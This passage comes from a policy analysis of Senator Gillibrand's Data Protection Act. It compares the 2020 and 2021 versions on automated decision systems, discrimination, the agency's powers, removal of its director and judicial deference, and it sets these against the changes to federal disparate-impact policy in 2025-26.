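The bill would still have left it unclear whether software that discriminates is itself "attributable to" the violation, or whether only the money saved by using it is. Everalbum's models were a product of the violation because they came from data that the company had allegedly misused. An employer, by contrast, might train its hiring software on lawfully collected records and break the law only when the software starts rejecting people. The text supports either reading in that case. It also does not specify whether a company that must disgorge an algorithm has to destroy it or hand it over.

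State attorneys general could have brought their suits in federal or state court and recovered their costs if they won, but no clause let individuals sue. A rejected applicant could have complained to the Agency or sued under an existing law such as Title VII. Public Citizen, which endorsed the bill, wanted it to come with new privacy laws that protect people's access to the courts.

### Would the Agency have duplicated the EEOC?

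The Greenlining Institute, a group that works for economic opportunity in communities of color, made the civil rights case for the bill. In a statement published by Gillibrand's office, its lawyer Vinhcent Le argued that algorithms "far too often manipulate and discriminate against people of color". Le wanted algorithms that control access to housing, credit and benefits to be tested, both to make existing civil rights laws work in the digital age and to help close the racial wealth gap. Testing is the strongest part of this case, because a person rejected by software sees only one decision and can't calculate a selection rate from it.

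The CHRO Association, which represents heads of human resources, objected that the Agency's mission would partly overlap with the EEOC's, though it called the extent of the overlap "unclear". It also questioned the need for provisions that other agencies already enforce.

The association itself pointed to two relevant clauses. Section 6 required the Agency to coordinate with the EEOC and other regulators "to promote consistent regulatory treatment of personal data", and section 13(b)(1) allowed joint investigations on civil rights matters. These clauses would have helped willing agencies share the work, but they did not establish which agency would go first or protect an employer that had satisfied the EEOC from a second case over the same software. The bill required the Agency to negotiate a coordination agreement with the Attorney General within 180 days of the transfer of the FTC's powers,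 and it could easily have required one with the EEOC too.

The EEOC, however, mostly acts on charges of discrimination, while the Agency could have examined a large employer's software before anyone complained. It could also have acted against a vendor that sold the same software to hundreds of employers, since the bill covered service providers.

### Federal policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The order's stated aim was to end the use of such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the civil rights law for organizations that receive federal money.

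The June 2026 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the executive branch on the law, went further and called the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional because they allow liability without regard to an employer's likely intent. It argued mainly that if employers can be liable for unequal results, they will watch the racial results of every test and change the test to avoid a lawsuit, which means making decisions because of race. Its example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did better on it. The Supreme Court ruled against the city in 2009.

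The opinion therefore treats disparate impact only as a way to find likely intentional discrimination. It presumes that selection methods such as aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and an employer need only show that a method is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose. The worker must prove that the method caused the disparity and that an alternative would work equally well, taking cost into account.

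The worry about incentives is reasonable, but the opinion's reading of Title VII is strained. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate-impact liability, the Supreme Court ruled for the workers even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. According to the opinion, there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination in that case, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may be true, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on it. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII and made the employer prove business necessity. A presumption that nearly every selection method is job-related removes much of that burden.

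The opinion would have directly threatened the 2021 bill, which required impact evaluations to recommend ways to reduce disparate impacts. Under the opinion's theory, retraining hiring software to change its racial results could itself be intentional discrimination, even if the new version never uses race.

The opinion does not bind the courts. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), a law firm's alert, warns that employers can still be liable under Title VII. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private and state-law claims remain available. Still, Reed Smith's *DOJ shifts stance on disparate impact* suggests that some employers may be tempted to cut back on checks such as four-fifths calculations.

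The EEOC has also moved to collect less evidence. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports, required since 1966, in which companies with at least 100 employees count their workers by sex, race and job category. Greene (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers* that this could affect efforts to protect workers from discrimination. The reports cover employees, not applicants, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but they can help investigators decide where to look for discrimination. Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* that the commission voted in October to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records.

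These changes weaken the employers' objection about overlap, since the Agency could hardly have duplicated work that the EEOC had stopped doing. The Agency might not have done that work either, because the same president could have replaced its director. State attorneys general could have sued without the director's approval, but they would have had to convince judges that "discriminatory" in section 12(2) included disparate impact.

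## What changed between the 2020 and 2021 versions?

Gillibrand introduced the first version, S. 3300, on February 13, 2020, without cosponsors. The U.S. Senate's *Data Protection Act of 2020* (2020) runs to 41 pages, and the 2021 bill to 91. Investigation and hearing procedures account for much of the extra length. The 2021 bill also made preventing discrimination part of the Agency's purpose, required the Agency to write rules where the 2020 bill only allowed it to, and banned some conduct directly. It dropped the 2020 bill's requirement that the Agency approve new high-risk uses of data before anyone could start them.

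| Subject | 2020 bill | 2021 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions | Evaluations behind decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, plus automated decisions about access | Any use of an automated decision system |
| Studies of high-risk practices | Named but not defined | Defined, with minimum contents |
| New high-risk practices | Rulemaking and approval among the Agency's functions | Neither |
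| Pay-for-privacy terms | Prohibition among the Agency's functions | Not mentioned |
| "Unfair" practices | Limited by a test of injury and benefits | No test |
| Costs and benefits of rules | Agency must consider them | No duty to analyze them |
| Mergers | Nothing | Agency reports on privacy |
| Funding | Money from Congress | Money from Congress, plus fees on large data aggregators |
| Firing the director | Only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | At will |
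| Agency's reading of the act | Nothing | Courts must defer if it is reasonable |

### A smaller change to automated decisions than it looks

The 2020 bill's list of high-risk practices began with any "systematic or extensive evaluation of personal data" by automated means that led to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person or household. This item closely follows Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which requires organizations to assess such processing in advance. The 2021 bill replaced it with any use of an automated decision system and dropped the condition about effects.

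But the 2020 list also had an item (E), which the 2021 bill kept almost unchanged. It covered decisions about access to a product, service, opportunity or benefit if they relied "to any extent" on automated processing, so the 2020 bill would already have applied to the employer that ranks applicants and the lender that buys a credit score. The new first item mostly added software that doesn't affect anyone's access to anything, like the bakery's flour program.

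The 2021 bill covers government software more clearly than the 2020 version did. The 2020 bill applied to any "person" that obtains personal data but did not define the word, which courts usually presume excludes federal and state governments. The 2021 bill defines it to include them. A state unemployment office that uses software to flag suspicious claims would have had a good argument for exemption under the 2020 bill, but the new definition removes that argument.

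The 2021 bill was in some ways weaker on data brokers. The 2020 list included any processing of data that an organization had not obtained directly from the person concerned, which would have covered a broker that resells a mailing list unchanged. The 2021 bill dropped that item, along with a rule that put a company under the Agency's closest supervision if it earned at least half its revenue from selling personal data. A broker with $5 million in revenue and files on 30,000 people would have met that test, but it falls below both 2021 thresholds.

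The 2020 bill called its two studies "ex-ante impact assessments" and "ex-post outcomes audits" but did not specify what either had to contain. Unless the Agency wrote its own standards, a company could have met the requirement with a page of general assurances, so the definitions in the 2021 bill were an improvement. The 2021 bill also dropped the word "audit", which usually means a check by someone else, though neither version required an outside auditor.

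### The lost power to approve new practices

Section 6(b)(10) of the 2020 bill tasked the Agency with starting a public rulemaking before any new high-risk practice "or other related profiling technique can be implemented". Section 6(b)(11) added "reviewing and approving new high-risk techniques or applications", with special attention to minors and sensitive data. American privacy regulators normally act after a product has caused harm. Under these two clauses, companies would have had to wait for the Agency before introducing a new high-risk practice, much as drug makers must wait for Food and Drug Administration approval before selling a new drug.

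There is a good case for this in hiring or lending. Complaints are a poor way to find a biased system, and a company that has built its business around one will resist giving it up. Under the 2021 bill, an employer could have used such software for years before the Agency examined it.

However, the text would not have achieved much of this. Both clauses were in a list of the Agency's "primary functions". No other section barred a company from starting a practice without approval, explained how to apply, or set a deadline or a standard for the decision. The Agency might have filled these gaps through its general power to write rules, but a company could have argued that a list of functions describes an agency's work and imposes no duties on anyone else.

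The number of decisions that item (E) covered would also have been a problem. Every employer with new software for ranking job applicants might have had to wait for a rulemaking, and federal rules often take more than a year. The Agency could have reduced its workload by writing one rule for all such software, but it would still have had to review new "applications".

The guide to the 2021 bill from Senator Gillibrand's office gives no reason for removing the approval power and does not mention that it had existed. The broader definition of high-risk practices may partly explain the removal. If every use of an automated decision system had needed approval, the flour program would have needed the Agency's approval too. The drafters could have avoided this by keeping approval only for decisions about matters such as jobs, credit and housing, but they dropped it entirely.

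The Agency might have been able to bring some of it back. The 2021 bill allowed rules for "auditing, preventing, or restricting" high-risk practices, and keeping hiring software off the market until the Agency has reviewed it is a restriction. Opponents would have cited the deleted clauses, but courts give little weight to a bill that an earlier Congress never passed. Their stronger argument would have been *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress for regulations of vast economic and political significance. A review system for one kind of software would have been much more likely to survive in court than one for the whole list.

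### Paying for privacy

The 2020 bill also tasked the Agency with ensuring fair contract terms, including by prohibiting "pay-for-privacy provisions" and take-it-or-leave-it terms of service. In the best-known example of pay-for-privacy, AT&T charged some home internet customers about $29 a month more, until 2016, if they did not let it use their browsing to target ads. Such charges make privacy harder to keep for people with less money.

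The 2021 bill mentions neither kind of term, and the guide again gives no reason. A ban would have needed careful limits, because supermarket loyalty cards also trade discounts for data, but the 2020 bill didn't define the terms. Under the 2021 bill, the Agency could still have challenged particular offers as unfair or abusive, but it would have had to argue that they were, whereas the 2020 bill already classed the terms as objectionable.

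### What would have counted as unfair?

Under section 8(b)(3) of the 2020 bill, the Agency could call a practice unfair only if it had a reasonable basis to conclude that:

- the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury;
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

The Agency could treat established public policy as evidence that a practice was unfair, but not as the main basis for that finding. Congress had put nearly the same limits on the FTC in 1994 and on the CFPB in 2010.

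Suppose a free weather app sells its users' locations unless they change a setting. Under this test, the company could have argued that users can avoid the sale by changing the setting and that the income keeps the app free, and the Agency would have had to answer both points. The 2021 bill removed the test and banned "unfair" and "abusive" practices without defining either word, even though the CFPB's statute defines "abusive."

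The old test fits privacy badly in places, because stigma, embarrassment and the fear of being watched are hard to measure, and a small loss to each of ten million people may not look substantial in any one case. Still, removing it would have left companies with little warning. The 2020 bill allowed action only against unfair or deceptive practices "as defined by the Agency", so the Agency had to define them first. The 2021 ban would have applied before the Agency had written any rule. A court might have borrowed the FTC's meaning of "unfair", on the theory that Congress knowingly repeated the term, but a company would have found out only through a lawsuit.

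The treatment of costs changed in the same direction. The 2020 bill required the Agency to consider "the potential benefits and costs" of its rules to individuals or groups. The 2021 bill required it to consider only their "impact" and added the disclaimer about cost-benefit analysis and budget-office review. The guide nonetheless lists benefits and costs among the things the Agency "shall consider".

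The guide is wrong on this point, since the text of a bill prevails over a summary. It was probably based on an earlier draft. It also describes data handling that "reveals" a person's protected class, which is the verb used in the 2020 bill. The U.S. Senate text of the 2021 bill uses "involves" instead.

The disclaimer would have given the Agency only limited protection. Even without a duty to do a formal analysis, an agency that ignores an important cost risks losing in court. The clause also would not have stopped a president from demanding budget-office review. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules for such review, and a director he could fire would have had trouble refusing. Oddly, the 2021 bill excused the Agency from formal analysis while its risk assessment made companies weigh the costs and benefits of their own practices.

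### Civil rights, mergers and fees

The 2020 bill already touched on civil rights. It included a finding that information systems without privacy protection "amplify bias", and it would have had the Agency study the civil rights effects of high-risk practices. But its stated purpose was only to protect privacy and limit the handling and misuse of personal data. The 2021 bill added preventing discrimination to that purpose, along with the Office of Civil Rights and the ban on discriminatory practices. The 2020 definition of personal data included age among the protected characteristics, but the 2021 list of protected classes omits it.

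The 2021 bill added merger reports, apparently without accounting for how many there would be. The Agency would have had to review "any merger" involving a large data aggregator, a category that could include a regional plumbing company with $26 million in revenue. In 2021 companies generally had to notify the antitrust agencies only of deals worth more than $92 million, so the Agency would have had to report on many deals that no one was required to tell it about.

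The 2020 bill relied on Congress to fund the Agency. The 2021 bill also let the director charge fees to large data aggregators, based on "any factor" the director thought appropriate. Fees would have protected the Agency's funding from a hostile Congress, but the lack of a cap would have made a lawsuit likely. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld charges that fund phone and internet subsidies, partly because the statute limited them to what was sufficient for the program. The Agency could have argued that its fees had a similar limit, since they could cover only its expenses.

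Other changes mattered less or look accidental. The 2021 bill extended the time limit for lawsuits from three to five years after discovery of a violation, and dropped business from the fields in which the director needed expertise. It replaced a duty on companies to respond to consumer complaints with a public complaint database. The 2020 bill had defined the "transfer date", when the FTC's rulemaking powers would move, as one year after enactment. The 2021 bill still used the term but didn't define it, so it was unclear when the powers would move.

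### Where the new wording came from

The definition of an automated decision system came from the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, an earlier version of Ron Wyden's bill. Wyden's definition was nearly identical but ended with the words "that impacts consumers", which would probably have excluded the flour program.

Most of the risk assessment also came from Wyden's bill, whose "impact assessment" covered the same topics in the same order and weighed benefits and costs using the same factors. Wyden's bill called for measures to minimize the risks, but the 2021 bill also let a company "accept" those risks. Wyden's bill would have required companies to address the results in a reasonable and timely way and, where reasonably possible, to consult outside auditors and experts. The 2021 bill has no equivalent of either duty.

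The other main source was Brown's draft. The Senate Banking Committee's *Brown’s Bill Would End Intrusive Data Collection By Empowering Consumers* (2020) announced it on June 18, four months after Gillibrand's first bill. Brown, then the committee's senior Democrat, called the usual "consent" model of privacy ineffective. People click "agree" without reading, so he wanted strict limits on what companies could do with data, whatever people had agreed to. The draft banned collecting, using or sharing personal data unless a company needed it for a purpose on a permitted list.

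The 2021 bill uses "permissible purpose" twice but never defines it. It describes a "service provider" as a company that handles data for another to carry out a permissible purpose, and it required the Agency to publish the permissible purposes for which data aggregators "purport to collect personal data". The phrase does not appear in the 2020 bill. The Fair Credit Reporting Act uses it, but only for the reasons a company may obtain a consumer report, such as a loan application. That meaning is far too narrow for a list of everyone who handles data on more than 10,000 people or households. Brown's draft is by far the most likely source, since it also used the term "data aggregator". The 2021 bill seems to have kept terms from that draft's ban without including the ban.

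### What the bill left out of Brown's draft

Brown's draft had three provisions on enforcement and discrimination that the 2021 bill lacked. It let individuals sue. It required annual evaluations of automated decision systems and made the evaluations public. If a system had a disparate impact, the organization using it had to justify that impact.

Together these would have made a large difference to an applicant rejected by the $40 million employer's software. She could have read the published evaluation, seen that the software shortlisted women at half the rate of men, and sued. The employer would then have had to justify the gap. Under the 2021 bill, she could have complained to the Agency, which might not have taken up the case.

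Businesses would have objected most to the lawsuits. If thousands of people can sue over one system, a company may settle a weak claim because defending it costs too much. That is a fair reason to limit private suits, but not to drop public evaluations, which cost little once a company has done the work. It also doesn't explain why the rule on justification is missing. Employers would have benefited from that rule too, because it would have made clear what defense they had.

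### From removal for cause to removal at will

The 2020 bill let the President remove the director only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The CFPB's statute used the same words for its director. On June 29, 2020, four months after Gillibrand introduced her bill, the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in *Seila Law v. CFPB*. The Court held, 5–4, that Congress could not give so much executive power to a single person whom the President could not freely dismiss. It left the rest of the CFPB intact.

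The president therefore had to be able to remove an agency's sole director at will, as Senator Gillibrand's office recognized. But *Seila Law* left in place *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case that allowed job protection for FTC members, and Chief Justice Roberts noted that Congress could turn the CFPB into a multimember body. Gillibrand could have kept the protection by proposing a commission, but she kept the single director. Six days after she introduced the 2021 bill, the Court confirmed in *Collins v. Yellen* that a single director had to be removable at will, applying *Seila Law* to the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency even though that agency had narrower powers than the CFPB.

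A commission has since become a less reliable alternative. President Trump fired FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 without claiming misconduct. That September the Supreme Court let the firing stand while her case continued, and in December it heard arguments on whether to overrule *Humphrey's Executor*. If presidents can fire commissioners freely, a commission has only practical advantages left. A new president has to replace several people to change its policy, and any commissioners who stay can publish dissents.

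The 2021 bill tried to control who would take over from a director. If the director died, resigned, fell ill or was absent, the President had to name the deputy, whom the director had chosen, as acting head. The clause does not mention firing, so a president who had dismissed a director could have argued that it did not apply and tried to install someone else.

### Would courts have deferred to the Agency?

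The 2021 version added Section 10(b)(6), under which courts had to accept the Agency's "reasonable or permissible interpretation" of the act where it was "silent or ambiguous", if the Agency had followed the required procedures for making rules or deciding cases. At the time this looked almost redundant, because courts already did much the same under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and may not defer to an agency just because the wording is unclear. If the clause was still valid, it would therefore have mattered far more after that ruling than when Gillibrand introduced it.

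It probably was, at least in part. *Chevron* rested on a presumption that when Congress leaves a statute unclear, it wants the agency to settle the meaning. The Court in *Loper Bright* called that presumption a fiction, but an express instruction doesn't depend on it. The decision also relied mainly on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies work, and Congress can make exceptions to that law in other statutes. The majority accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, for example by letting it define a particular term.

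The constitutional counterargument is that judges decide what the law is, a principle the majority opinion also drew on. Justice Thomas wrote separately that *Chevron* deference violated the separation of powers. On that view, judges cannot accept an agency's reading of a law in place of their own, even if Congress orders them to. An instruction that covers every gap in a 91-page bill is also much broader than permission to define one term, and a court might have refused to apply it to disputes about the extent of the Agency's own power.

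The Agency might not have needed the clause for its rules on discrimination. Section 10(b)(2)(C) separately ordered it to write rules identifying "discriminatory" practices, which is close to the kind of delegation that *Loper Bright* allows. A rule that included disparate impact would have had a good chance of being upheld on that basis alone. The Agency's readings of the other privacy laws it was to administer, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, would have had less protection, because the clause covered only interpretations of "this Act".

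Judicial deference would also have benefited whoever ran the Agency. If one director had read "discriminatory" to include disparate impact, the next could have written a rule that excluded it, and a court following section 10(b)(6) might have had to accept both readings.
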